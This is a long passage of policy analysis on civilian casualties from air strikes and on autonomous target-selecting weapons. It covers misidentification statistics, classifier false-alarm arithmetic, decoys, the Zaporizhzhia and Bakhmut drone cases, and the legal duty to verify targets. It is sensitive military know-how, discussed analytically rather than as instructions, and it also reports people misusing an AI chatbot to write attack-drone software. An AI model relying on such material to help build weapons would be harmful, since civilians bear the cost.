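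| Secondary explosions | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of deaths and injuries |

The shares overlap because one strike can have several causes. Hathaway and Khan also count mistaken judgements about proportionality before a strike as a cause. They found that at least a quarter of all casualties came from strikes where that judgement was questionable. In one of these, American forces levelled a house to kill two fighters who had tried to enter the compound, and killed eight members of a family inside.

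The files probably understate misidentification. If a man with a cart walks into view just before impact, the crew can see and report this. But a crew that mistakes a family for fighters sees bodies where it expected them, and may record a success. Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who worked on an official study of civilian deaths, warned with a colleague that forces with few troops on the ground would systematically undercount such errors. In the 1,311 assessments, investigators visited the site in only one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two.

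The ground sample has weaknesses too. If the 17 per cent refers to the 35 fully investigated sites, it represents six strikes, and even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly lie between about 8 and 33 per cent. The sites were not chosen at random, because reporters had to be able to reach them and find survivors.

### Deliberate and dynamic strikes compared

According to Huntley, several reviews found that mistakes that kill civilians are more likely in dynamic and self-defence strikes than in deliberate ones. Staff have less time than they would for a deliberate strike and must use whatever sensors and weapons are available. A self-defence strike responds to an attack, or to signs that one is imminent, and often needs no formal estimate of civilian harm. Someone on the ground may have authority to order a strike that would otherwise need a general's approval.

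But Khan reports that misidentification was just as frequent in strikes planned far in advance. In January 2017, a planned strike on an ISIS "foreign fighter headquarters" in Mosul destroyed three family homes and killed 16 civilians, but left ISIS buildings down the street untouched. The military found no evidence of civilian casualties in 82 seconds of footage taken afterwards, and did not acknowledge the deaths until 2020.

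The two claims are compatible, since Huntley's covers every kind of mistake and Khan's covers only misidentification. Khan's finding is hard to interpret without knowing how many strikes of each kind there were. If nine strikes in ten were dynamic, equal numbers of misidentifications would mean a planned strike was nine times as likely to involve a misidentification. But equal rates would mean planning made no difference. About six misidentified strikes are too few to support either conclusion.

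The Pentagon commissioned RAND's *Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa and Its Implications for Future Conflicts* to examine the 2017 battle for Raqqa, then the de facto capital of ISIS. *Civilian Casualties*, a reprint of RAND's summary by the Syrian activist group Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently, describes interviews with more than 80 people and a review of strike logs and casualty records. The vast majority of air strikes were dynamic. Local fighters pinned down by snipers often called for a strike, and American planners might have only minutes to look for civilians. Aerial cameras could not see families in basements, and the fighters often preferred to bring down a whole building rather than lose people searching it.

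This evidence explains how haste can kill civilians, but the battle had too few deliberate strikes to show how well they would have done in the same streets. The evidence is even less informative about moving targets, because many of the dynamic strikes hit buildings.

A few very deadly strikes can dominate any comparison of deaths. In June 2015, a planned attack on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, set off a huge secondary explosion and killed as many as 70 civilians, though planners had expected no civilian deaths. In March 2017, a dynamic strike on two snipers in Mosul brought down a building and killed more than 100 people sheltering there. The Americans had not misidentified the target in either case.

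Even the number of deaths is uncertain. The Pentagon acknowledged 178 civilian deaths from its strikes and shelling in Raqqa, while outside groups had identified 744. Al-Monitor (2022) gives RAND's range as 744 to 1,600. For Iraq and Syria as a whole, The Cipher Brief compares 1,190 deaths the Pentagon had acknowledged by January 2019 with at least 7,200 counted by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. Outside counts can include deaths from other causes, but a gap this large could easily obscure a difference between types of strike.

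Poor record-keeping makes the problem worse. According to RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), each command kept its data on separate spreadsheets, and one officer knew records were missing but could not say how many. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, an assessment by RAND and the research organisation CNA, concluded that the Pentagon was not organised to analyse patterns in civilian casualties over time.

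### A platoon leader's mistake

Soldiers on the ground also misidentify people. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, in August 2009. They had been fighting for twenty hours. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was close, his snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

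His sources all agreed, but agreement is weaker evidence when people influence one another. If three observers are each wrong one time in ten and judge independently, all three will be wrong one time in 1,000. If the second and third mostly confirm what the first has told them, the figure is closer to one in ten. The intercepts may have led everyone on that ridge to expect an enemy.

Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped him. He still wants a person to decide in close combat, because a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He believes that telling these apart takes judgement that AI does not have. He is more open to autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to mistake for a target.

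A sceptic could reply that Ramos's story shows human judgement failing in exactly the conditions where he wants to rely on it. The people watching Ahmadi in Kabul were also trying to infer intent from behaviour. Ramos's experience supports using software to challenge a soldier's belief before he fires. It cannot show whether software would make fewer mistakes than a soldier if it took the decision, since that depends on how often each is wrong about the same scenes.

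### Measuring errors per strike

Moving targets could have a worse record simply because forces attack more of them near the fighting, where crews are hurried and civilians are trapped. In the invented figures below, crews make errors in 4 per cent of strikes near the fighting and 1 per cent of strikes far from it, whether or not the target is moving.

| | Errors near the fighting | Errors far from the fighting | All errors |
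|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed targets | 4 in 100 strikes | 9 in 900 strikes | 13 in 1,000 strikes |
| Moving targets | 36 in 900 strikes | 1 in 100 strikes | 37 in 1,000 strikes |

Overall, moving targets appear nearly three times as error-prone, and a general who looked only at the last column would blame the wrong thing.

A fair comparison would start with a complete log of strikes, including those recorded as successes. Investigators would draw a random sample and note whether each target was moving, whether a person or the weapon had picked it, and whether the strike was deliberate or dynamic. They would then compare fixed and moving targets at similar distances from the fighting, in similar neighbourhoods, with similar weapons and similar time to decide. They would need to visit the sites, or find equally good evidence, without knowing what the military had concluded. They would also need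 to count each of the four kinds of error separately, because a strike can hit the right vehicle and still kill a family that nobody saw.

In 2017, Khan and the journalist Anand Gopal surveyed 103 strikes in three areas of northern Iraq, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and found that about one in five had killed civilians. The American-led coalition's figures implied about one in 157. The survey measured deaths, so it could not show how often crews had misidentified a target.

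If the true error rates were 2 per cent for fixed targets and 4 per cent for moving ones, investigators would need roughly 1,140 strikes of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. American forces carried out more than 50,000 air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan over about five years, so there were enough strikes. Investigators would also need records of attacks that crews called off, because if crews abandon doubtful attacks on moving vehicles more often than attacks on buildings, the strikes that go ahead will make moving targets look easier to identify than they are.

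## How weapons misidentify targets through their sensors

The people who followed Zemari Ahmadi through Kabul were trying to judge his intentions. A weapon that searches for its own target usually only measures an object's shape, heat or radio signal, and attacks if the measurements are close enough to a stored description. It therefore avoids some human mistakes, since a driver's suspicious behaviour will not make a Corolla match the description of a rocket launcher. But it can attack a lorry whose outline is close enough to the description, however innocently the driver behaves.

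### From detection to attack

Suppose the commander sends a drone with a camera to find the launcher. Its software first has to detect something worth examining, such as a vehicle-sized patch that differs from the road around it. If branches hide the launcher, the software detects nothing there to examine and goes no further.

The software then compares the patch with the target profile. The ICRC notes that not every autonomous weapon uses AI. Engineers can write a profile as a set of rules, for instance that the object must be 9 to 12 metres long with a hot engine at the front, or they can train a neural network on labelled pictures. According to IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, developers typically use thousands of images to teach such software broad categories like "military truck" or "person". In a trained network, the profile consists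 of many numerical settings. Nobody can tell from reading them whether the network treats steel pipes as rocket tubes, so testers have to show it lorries carrying pipes to find out.

If the resulting score passes the confidence threshold, the drone attacks. But a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine in ten such objects are launchers, because on a road that no launcher uses, every object that scores 0.9 has been misidentified.

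While the drone closes in, tracking software matches the vehicle in one frame to the vehicle in the next. If the launcher and a civilian lorry go under a bridge together, the tracker may follow the lorry when they emerge, even though the classifier identified the launcher correctly. In the engagement that follows, the drone has to steer to the target without hitting anything else.

The labels that developers choose can also cause misidentification. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes a small freelance group that used Anthropic's Claude to help write software for a swarm of attack drones. The group trained a classifier on captured footage from Ukraine to sort targets into "friendly" and "enemy", with Russian systems on the friendly list. The onboard model could also select targets from a "person" class. A farmer's lorry does not clearly fit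 either "friendly" or "enemy". If developers provide no civilian category, a high "enemy" score may mean only that the lorry looks more like Ukrainian equipment than Russian.

### Recognising a radar and recognising a vehicle

An air-defence radar has to transmit to work, and a seeker like Harpy's can recognise it by the frequency, length and spacing of its pulses. Few civilian machines share that combination. Darkness, mud and paint don't affect the signal.

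The angle of view and the load, among other things, change how a vehicle looks to a camera. Armies mount some rocket launchers on ordinary lorry chassis, so from the front a launcher and a civilian lorry may look nearly identical. A target profile based on appearance therefore has to allow for a lot of variation, or a drone using it will miss real launchers. But the more variation the profile allows, the more civilian vehicles will match it.

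A radar's signal can reveal its type but not its owner, and both Russia and Ukraine began the present war with Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence systems. In March 2003 an American F-16 in Iraq fired a HARM, a missile that homes in on radar signals, at the radar of an American Patriot battery. Crews can also switch off their radar while a missile is on its way, which leaves it without a signal to follow. During the 1999 war over Kosovo, a stray HARM hit a house on the edge of Sofia, in Bulgaria.

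A receiver built to find radars cannot detect people near the target. A camera can, but only if they are in view and the developers have trained the software to look for people. To protect civilians, the developers would also need to set the software to stop an attack on weak evidence of a person but start one only on strong evidence of a launcher.

### How far a launcher can travel

Suppose a surveillance drone loses sight of a launcher driving away at 40 km/h. Fifteen minutes later, the launcher could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was last seen, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After half an hour, the radius has doubled and the area has quadrupled to about 1,257 square kilometres.

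A launcher mostly keeps to roads, which limits where it could be, but civilian lorries use the same roads. A small search area helps only if the weapon arrives quickly. A launcher at the centre of a rectangle six kilometres by four could cross the nearest edge in three minutes.

American engineers developed a small munition called LOCAAS to search large areas. It had a jet engine that could run for up to half an hour and a laser scanner for recognising vehicles. According to an industry slide in the Federation of American Scientists' *Critical Targets*, four of them could search up to 100 square nautical miles (about 343 square kilometres) and distinguish mobile launchers from other targets. The United States never put LOCAAS into service.

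In the 1980s the US Navy fielded an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that could search for its target. It could fly more than 400 kilometres, which took about half an hour. In that time a warship at 30 knots could travel about 28 kilometres in any direction, so it might be anywhere in an area of about 2,400 square kilometres. The missile flew low towards the ship's expected position, then began a search pattern with its own radar. It also carried a receiver that could help identify ships by their radar transmissions.

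The open sea is one of the easier places for a weapon to search, but merchant ships and neutral warships use it too, and on a simple radar a large tanker can give a stronger echo than a frigate. The US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile could fly far beyond the horizon of the ship that launched it, so the crew relied on others to report which ships were in the area. The Navy never fired one in combat and withdrew the type in the 1990s, after the Soviet fleet it was meant to fight was no longer the main threat.

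### Why most matches can be wrong

Suppose a district contains 10 launchers and 1,000 civilian lorries. A classifier detects 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the lorries. If drones examine every vehicle once, the software will flag about 9.5 launchers and 20 lorries. About two-thirds of the vehicles it flags are therefore lorries, even though it classifies almost 98 per cent of all vehicles correctly.

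Overall accuracy is nearly useless here. Software that never flagged anything would classify 99 per cent of the vehicles correctly, because 1,000 of the 1,010 are lorries. A commander needs to know how many lorries the software wrongly flags and how many lorries are in the area.

The alternatives below use the same invented classifier. The stricter threshold reduces the share of launchers the classifier detects to 80 per cent and the share of lorries it flags to 0.2 per cent.

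| Situation | Launchers flagged | Lorries flagged | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 launchers, 1,000 lorries | 9.5 | 20 | 68% |
| Same vehicles, stricter threshold | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| 10 launchers, 50 lorries | 9.5 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 launchers, 50 lorries, stricter threshold | 8 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 10 launchers, no civilian vehicles | 9.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 launcher, 1,000 lorries | 0.95 | 20 | 95% |

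The stricter threshold spares 18 lorries but lets one or two more launchers escape. Those launchers may be used to kill people too, so the strictest setting isn't necessarily the most humane. Not every classifier offers such a good trade-off. If a lorry loaded with pipes looks like a launcher on camera, its score will exceed any reasonable threshold.

Choosing a place with few civilian vehicles works well even with mediocre software, which is a strong reason to limit the search area. But a curfew only takes lorries off the road, and the drone can still see the ones parked in yards. The commander could restrict the drone to moving vehicles, but it would then miss a parked launcher. As her forces destroy launchers, the lorries remain, so a growing share of later matches will be false, as the last row of the table shows.

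Armed forces have their own reason to care about false targets, since a munition of this kind has one warhead and cannot destroy the launcher after hitting a lorry. *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* (Rosario, 2007), a thesis by a US Air Force captain, examines where to set the sensor threshold when a real target is hidden among randomly scattered false ones.

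A designer concerned only with wasted munitions would probably lower the threshold for attacking as the drone's fuel ran low, because a drone that attacks nothing is wasted anyway. That would make the last minutes of the search the most dangerous for people in the district. If commanders also want to avoid killing lorry drivers, they should keep the threshold unchanged and accept that some drones will come down unused.

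### Unfamiliar conditions and decoys

The 2 per cent rate in the example is an average over a particular set of lorries. If 50 of the 1,000 were carrying long pipes and the software flagged half of those, it would flag 25 lorries with pipes and, at the old rate, 19 of the other 950. False matches would rise from 20 to 44, and more than four in five matches would be wrong. If the test included no lorries carrying pipes, the reported rate would still be 2 per cent.

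Snow, smoke and an unusual camera angle can also cause a weapon to misidentify a target, and so can changes that soldiers make to their equipment. Russian crews have welded metal shells over some tanks, so large that the tanks look more like sheds. Software trained on prewar pictures might miss these tanks, and retraining it to recognize them might make it mistake real sheds for tanks.

Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* distinguishes static software, which does not change after deployment, from software that keeps learning. Testers can run static software through known scenarios to find its weaknesses. Their certification is less reliable if the software later changes, particularly since an enemy can manipulate what it learns from. Static software also needs new tests when its surroundings change. The pipe lorries in the example raised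 the error rate even though the software stayed the same.

An enemy can also build decoys. An inflatable launcher with a heater inside may match the target profile perfectly, so requiring a closer match would not prevent the error. Ukraine has used wooden copies of American rocket launchers to draw Russian missiles. A decoy in an empty field wastes a weapon, but if soldiers put one beside a block of flats, the weapon may work as designed and still kill residents.

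Soldiers can cover a launcher so that it looks like a delivery lorry. The attacker may respond by widening the target profile or lowering the threshold for a match, which puts real delivery lorries at greater risk. Better software might recognise the disguise from some small detail, but the soldiers will then try to hide that detail.

### One flaw in many weapons

Suppose 100 drone operators each see a lorry carrying pipes, and each has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking it for a launcher. If they judge independently, there will be one mistake on average, and the chance of more than five is below one in 1,000. If 100 drones instead run the same software, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it treats every such lorry as a launcher, the average is still one mistake, but there is a 99 per cent chance of no mistakes and a 1 per cent chance of 100.

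Human crews can also share a mistake, especially when they have all been briefed to look for a white Corolla, but copies of a program share its flaws more completely. Once engineers find a flaw, they can correct it in every drone that hasn't yet taken off. No one can correct the habits of 100 operators as thoroughly.

If the drones fly one after another and an observer reports the first mistake in time, commanders can stop the attack after one lorry is hit. They cannot call off the rest if the drones launch together without radio links.

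Drones from different makers may share flaws if they are trained on the same images. In March 2026 Ukraine's then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that partners could use millions of annotated frames from thousands of combat missions, according to Antena 3's *Războiul viitorului* (2026). A collection that large should help developers cover unusual conditions. But if the people who labelled it repeatedly made the same mistake, several countries' weapons could learn it. Buses and school minibuses are also probably much rarer in footage from the front than in an ordinary town.

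### The Zaporizhzhia petrol station

In the spring of 2026, Russia began testing an AI-guided version of the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, around the southern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian interceptor drones first brought some down in late June. *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time* (sUAS News, 2026) reports that the Russians typically launched up to ten of them at various times of day and that the drones were hard to detect. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reports that Russia was deploying them in large numbers in the region by 3 July.

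The news site Irtafax reported that Russian drones attacked petrol stations in the city from the morning of 6 July, and that Ukrainian forces shot down 58 drones over it that day. One that got through exploded near a petrol station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. RegioNews carried what appears to be the first official account of the strike, which gave two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy.

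Seven weeks later, The New York Times reported that the drone had picked its final target by itself. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises how Ukrainian investigators think it worked. An operator programmed the drone to fly to a specific place, such as a petrol station. It stayed on course by comparing the ground below with stored images of the terrain. Near the end of the flight, software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks picked one to hit.

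A Russian drone killed three civilians in Ukraine when it failed to clear an apartment building on the approach to its target, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

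The evidence that the drone was autonomous is good but incomplete. The drone was one of about six in a group, and none of them transmitted radio signals. Investigators found that drones of this type had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. That makes a remote pilot very unlikely, but a drone without an antenna could also fly to programmed coordinates. The evidence that software chose the aim point comes from the onboard Nvidia computer, which the Russians had not encrypted. Ukrainian experts said its code showed which kinds of object the drone would attack.

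Ukrainian officials told reporters that they had read the module from the drone that struck the city. The Insider mentions modules only from the wreckage of other drones. The New York Times photographed modules in two of those drones but did not show the wreckage of the fatal one. The claim about the fatal drone therefore depends on the account of Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war, though the other wreckage makes it believable.

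Human operators chose the petrol station. If the station was the target, it was fixed and preselected, and the software only refined the aim. The drone might then not count as an autonomous weapon under the definition the Geneva experts adopted in September. If the target was the propane tank, the software identified it, and the definition probably does apply. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is right about the tank, but the operators also selected the petrol station, where people stop to buy fuel.

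The drone hit a building on the way to its target, a failure of flight control that a better classifier would not have prevented. No one has shown that a mistaken match caused the deaths. An accurate hit might have been worse, since it would have set off a propane tank at a petrol station with people nearby. Neither Meduza nor Tom's Hardware reports any military use of the station, so the decision to attack it needs at least as much explanation as the software does.

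A human pilot might have spared them. The Austrian colonel Markus Reisner, quoted in the Slovenian report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, points out that a pilot can hesitate or change his mind at the last moment, while an algorithm reacts to a matching pattern regardless of who is nearby. A pilot watching the video might also have steered over the building. But someone had already sent this drone to a petrol station in a city, and a pilot with the same orders might have flown into the tank.

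Residents have since put up plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. Whether this protects anyone depends partly on what a drone does when it cannot find a tank. It might crash in an empty lot or fly at something else with the same rounded shape.

### The Ukrainian test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist reported that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers without any human choosing the individual targets. The attack happened in 2024, near the eastern cities of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar.

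Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said ten quadcopters had flown autonomously to the front line with orders to search for and attack targets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). He said nobody could see their video and "everything it sees will be killed". Drones with human pilots later inspected the area and found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

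Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes the mission as a one-off test and notes that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Officials were discussing with defence companies whether to relax those rules. Fedorov told The New York Times that Ukraine has since tested another autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

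Kokhanovskyy's account, if true, shows that such an attack was possible, but it gives very little evidence of how accurate the drones were. Two soldiers and a lorry account for at most three of the ten drones. The others may have missed, found nothing or hit a tree. The inspection also could not show how many objects the drones had flown over and correctly left alone.

Even if all ten drones had hit soldiers or military vehicles, the true error rate could plausibly have been as high as one in four, because a weapon that errs that often would still hit correct targets ten times out of ten about 6 per cent of the time. Ten correct hits would also not have shown that the drones could tell soldiers from civilians, because an instruction to attack everything in view does not require that ability. Such an instruction is tolerable only where commanders have very good reason to think that no civilians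 remain.

IBTimes Australia reports that developers argue self-targeting drones can be more precise than a human pilot in battlefield conditions. This may be true of flying the last few hundred metres, particularly under jamming, but precise flying does not ensure that the drone has identified the right target. The accounts of the Zaporizhzhia strike and the Bakhmut test give no measured rate of correct or false identifications for either weapon. The Nvidia module in another Russian drone, the MS001, can perform 67 trillion operations a second, but processing speed does not show how reliably a drone can recognise a pipe lorry.

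### What tests would have to measure

The most useful single figure would be the share of civilian vehicles that a weapon flags as targets at the threshold its users actually set. To establish with 95 per cent confidence that this share is below one in 1,000, testers would need to run the software on about 3,000 different civilian vehicles without a single false match. Testing it on 100 pictures each of 30 vehicles would not be enough, because repeated pictures of the same vehicle add little new evidence.

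The developer should publish the share of real launchers detected at the same threshold used to measure false alarms. Otherwise it could report a low false-alarm rate from a strict setting and a high detection rate from a loose one, a combination no drone would achieve. It should also break down the results by season, camera angle and load, since an average can hide a high error rate on pipe lorries. People who don't work for the developer should build the decoys and keep them secret until the test. Testers should repeat at least a sample of the trials after every software change.

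Human operators should then look at the same footage for the same few seconds, since Wood's argument requires that comparison. This would also show whether people and software make the same mistakes. A human check is worth some delay if the operators reject most of the lorries that the software wrongly flags, but it adds little if they also mistake the pipe lorries for targets.

Testers should also score what is around the target. A drone that correctly identifies a launcher beside a crowded bus stop gets full marks in an ordinary recognition test. A better test would record how often the drone attacks with people inside the area its warhead could reach, including people its camera cannot see.

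Combat evidence will be harder to get, because an attack drone usually destroys its own computer and a drone without a radio link sends nothing back. Armed forces could get some of it by running the software in the background on drones whose operators still choose every target, and recording which vehicles it would have attacked. Analysts could then check those vehicles against later footage. If the software wrongly picked fewer civilian vehicles than the operators did on the same roads, supporters of the category-and-area view would have evidence they can't get from Bakhmut. Commanders would have a good reason to keep the software out of towns if it picked more.

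## Whether a target can be verified before launch

The law of armed conflict requires the people responsible for an attack to check their target, but when they launch a weapon that searches for targets by itself, they do not yet have a particular target to check. This legal problem would remain even if the software picked fewer civilian vehicles than human operators did.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, puts this duty on the people who plan an attack or decide to launch it. They must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that no other rule protects it. The United States never joined the treaty but accepts the duty as customary law. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so a commander may consider the danger to scouts or a shortage of surveillance aircraft. An earlier draft required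 attackers to "ensure" that they had identified the target, but Britain objected that this was unrealistic, and the drafters settled for a duty of effort. A commander who checks carefully has therefore not necessarily broken the rule if she still hits a civilian lorry. If she could easily have checked and didn't, she has probably broken it even if she hits a launcher.

### Four parts of one duty

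Sari divides verification into four tasks. For the radar station, they look like this:

- Gathering information: analysts collect images of the building and intercept its emissions.
- Judging reliability: reviewers ask how old the images are and whether the intercepts really came from this site.
- Classifying the object in law: a legal adviser considers whether the station is a military objective and whether any special protection applies.
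- Confirming that the object struck is the one assessed: somebody makes sure that the coordinates in the missile belong to the building in the file.

The last task, which Sari calls individuation, matters most in the dispute over autonomous weapons. He argues that people must verify a specific object, because the treaty refers to "the objectives to be attacked". Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not show that a particular vehicle on the road is one. He finds support in the trial of Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav general whose forces shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik in 1991. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. The possibility that enemy troops were somewhere inside the walls was not enough.

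For a preselected fixed target, people can complete all four tasks before launch, but they have to keep the result current. The British military manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters, which stops being a military objective once the unit moves elsewhere. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, the duty to verify a target continues after it is put on an approved list. The attacker's headquarters may have validated the radar station weeks before the strike, relying on the file's description of it.

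A cruise missile's crew usually cannot look at the target just before the strike, so a fresh image before launch must replace that final check. If the target file is wrong, as it reportedly was at Minab, the missile can hit the exact object that staff assessed and verification will still have failed. Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The crew can act on a late warning if the missile can receive new orders in flight.

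### The Harpy and the SPICE-250

Sari uses two models to show how the work divides when the weapon selects the object. One is based on the Harpy, which, according to its manufacturer, breaks off its attack if the target radar stops transmitting. The other is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael, which uses a camera and software trained to recognise types of target.

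In the standard use Rafael describes, a pilot chooses a target type and assigns a particular target to each bomb, so a person has chosen the object in advance. Rafael has said that users may set their own rules on whether a bomb that cannot find its target may attack another. Sari imagines a more autonomous weapon that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and selects which to attack.

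| Task | Cruise missile sent to the radar station | Harpy | Searching weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Staff study the building | Staff study types of radar; the weapon detects emissions | Staff study types of vehicle; the weapon looks for candidates |
| Judging reliability | Staff review the file | Staff set how close a match must be; the weapon scores the signal | Staff set the threshold; the weapon scores the image |
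| Classifying in law | Staff classify this building | Staff classify hostile radars as a group | Staff classify each group of targets |
| Confirming the object | Staff check the coordinates against the file | The weapon matches a particular emitter | The weapon matches a particular vehicle and follows it until impact |

The Harpy has relatively little to work out on its own. Staff decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, and the weapon recognises one by its defining feature, the radar signal it emits. It also dives as soon as it finds a match, so it does not have to track the object for long.

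The camera-guided weapon faces a harder task because it relies on visual features as substitutes for the legally relevant facts. A vehicle is a military objective because it is a self-propelled gun, but the software may be responding to a long straight edge above a set of tracks, which a tracked crane could also have. The weapon must also follow the right vehicle from recognition to impact. Sari adds that if the software can change its own profile or threshold after launch, it is hard to tell whether the weapon is applying the staff's legal classification or changing it.

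In both models, the people who launch the weapon can only partly verify its targets. They can classify a group of targets, but they cannot confirm an object that the weapon has not yet found. Sari concludes that the duty to verify continues after activation, and that either the machine or a person must complete the verification before the strike.

### Why proportionality cannot be settled at launch

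If nobody knows before launch which vehicle the drone will select, nobody can yet weigh the value of destroying that vehicle against the harm to the people beside it. Sari goes further and argues that the proportionality rule applies only once a person or machine has chosen a specific military objective. The same problem affects the choice of weapon and warhead, since a small warhead may be the right precaution beside a house but unnecessary in a field. Article 57 also requires attackers who can choose between targets of similar military value to pick the one that endangers civilians least. If the drone finds two launchers, a person or machine has to compare them at that point.

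Proportionality seems to apply, at least in part, before the drone finds a target. The treaty forbids deciding to launch an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, and a commander who sends a drone into a crowded market can foresee much of the likely harm before it picks a vehicle. Sari's argument is more convincing as a claim that the commander cannot finish the assessment at launch than as a claim that proportionality does not yet apply.

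The expected number of deaths can hide the risk of an excessive strike. Suppose a launcher is equally likely to be at any of 20 places. Nobody is near 19 of them, but 20 people are asleep beside the other. If a strike there would kill them all, the expected number of deaths is one. A commander who would accept one death to destroy the launcher, but never 20, might approve the search based on that average. She needs a way to stop the strike if the launcher is beside the sleeping people.

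Sari gives three ways to complete the assessment after launch. In one, the drone sends what it sees to a person, who judges whether it should strike. That person can notice the sleeping family's house, but this method slows the attack and needs a radio link that the enemy has not jammed.

The second option is to automate the judgement. Software could estimate how many people are within range of the warhead, but it would also have to decide whether that number is excessive for this launcher at this moment. Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI cannot reliably make such judgements. More capable models may change that assessment, but they would have to run on board if the drone had no link. They would also be difficult to test. Testers can check whether a vehicle was a launcher, but experienced officers may disagree about how many civilian deaths destroying it would justify,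 so testers often have no agreed answer to score the software against.

Finally, designers can programme the drone to break off the attack whenever civilians may be at risk. This requires less of the software, which never has to determine how much harm would be acceptable. It also makes the weapon much less useful. Sari points out that avoiding civilian objects is harder than avoiding civilians, and in a district there is nearly always a house or a shop near the road. An enemy who learned the rule could protect launchers by parking them beside houses. Moyes's warning about people the sensors miss also applies here.

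### The Red Cross's answer

The ICRC demands that commanders judge every possible strike before activating the weapon because it believes that deciding whether an attack is lawful "cannot be delegated to machine processes". It treats activation as the start of the attack and cites as precedent a 1996 agreement on landmines, which applies several rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine. Lawyers disagree about whether the comparison works, and some think an attack begins only when the weapon selects an object or releases force.

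In the example with 20 places, the ICRC would not let the commander rely on the average. She could not go ahead with the search unless she could exclude the one place with sleeping people. She also usually could not add together the military value of several strikes to justify the harm from one. The ICRC allows an exception where the strikes are part of one attack, as when several loitering weapons attack the radars of a single air-defence system. She could then judge each radar's value as part of the attack on the whole system.

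Sari has two main objections. First, he doubts that anyone can separate technical work, which the ICRC lets machines do, from legal judgement. In his view, when the drone compares a lorry with a profile, it is gathering and assessing the information that Article 57 requires, and the result determines whether the lorry counts as a launcher. Second, he argues that the ICRC's position implies that nobody could ever lawfully use an autonomous weapon, because only people may verify the target and they must do so before activation, when the weapon has not yet found it. The lawyers Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not.

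The ICRC's concern can be resolved where people can confirm before launch that everything that might match the target profile is a lawful target, as with an enemy warship alone at sea. The weapon still has to find and hit the ship, but a cruise missile also has to reach the right coordinates, and few people would call that legal judgement. The ICRC's August 2026 proposal to limit these weapons to objects that are military by nature would make this confirmation easier, though civilian lorries on a road might still match the profile.

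Where people cannot verify everything themselves, the ICRC would not allow the weapon to be used. Sari would let the machine finish the verification if it can meet the standard the law requires of people and if the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. He argues that Article 57 places the duty to verify on those who plan or decide on an attack, without prescribing the instruments they must use. But the article also requires them to do "everything feasible". If a person can check the vehicle more reliably than the drone can, and the delay would not ruin the attack, he thinks the law requires her to do it. His argument therefore does not allow a commander to leave out the operator merely because the software is adequate.

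### How much doubt the law allows

Sari's test depends on how sure an attacker has to be, and governments have never agreed on this. Additional Protocol I requires attackers, in case of doubt, to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that objects normally used by civilians, such as houses and schools, are not serving a military purpose. It does not define doubt. The ICRC's 1987 commentary said attackers should seek more information even when doubt is slight. Many lawyers consider this unrealistic because some doubt nearly always remains in war.

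Countries differ on how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Britain gives people the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial". Norway asks whether the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain look for reasonable certainty. The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief based on more than speculation. American forces must often positively identify a target, but Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, treat this as a military policy that can be stricter than the law.

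Schmitt, a professor of international law, and Schauss, an American military lawyer, reject a fixed threshold. They argue that a commander may accept more doubt when the target is more valuable. Roughly, their test permits an attack if

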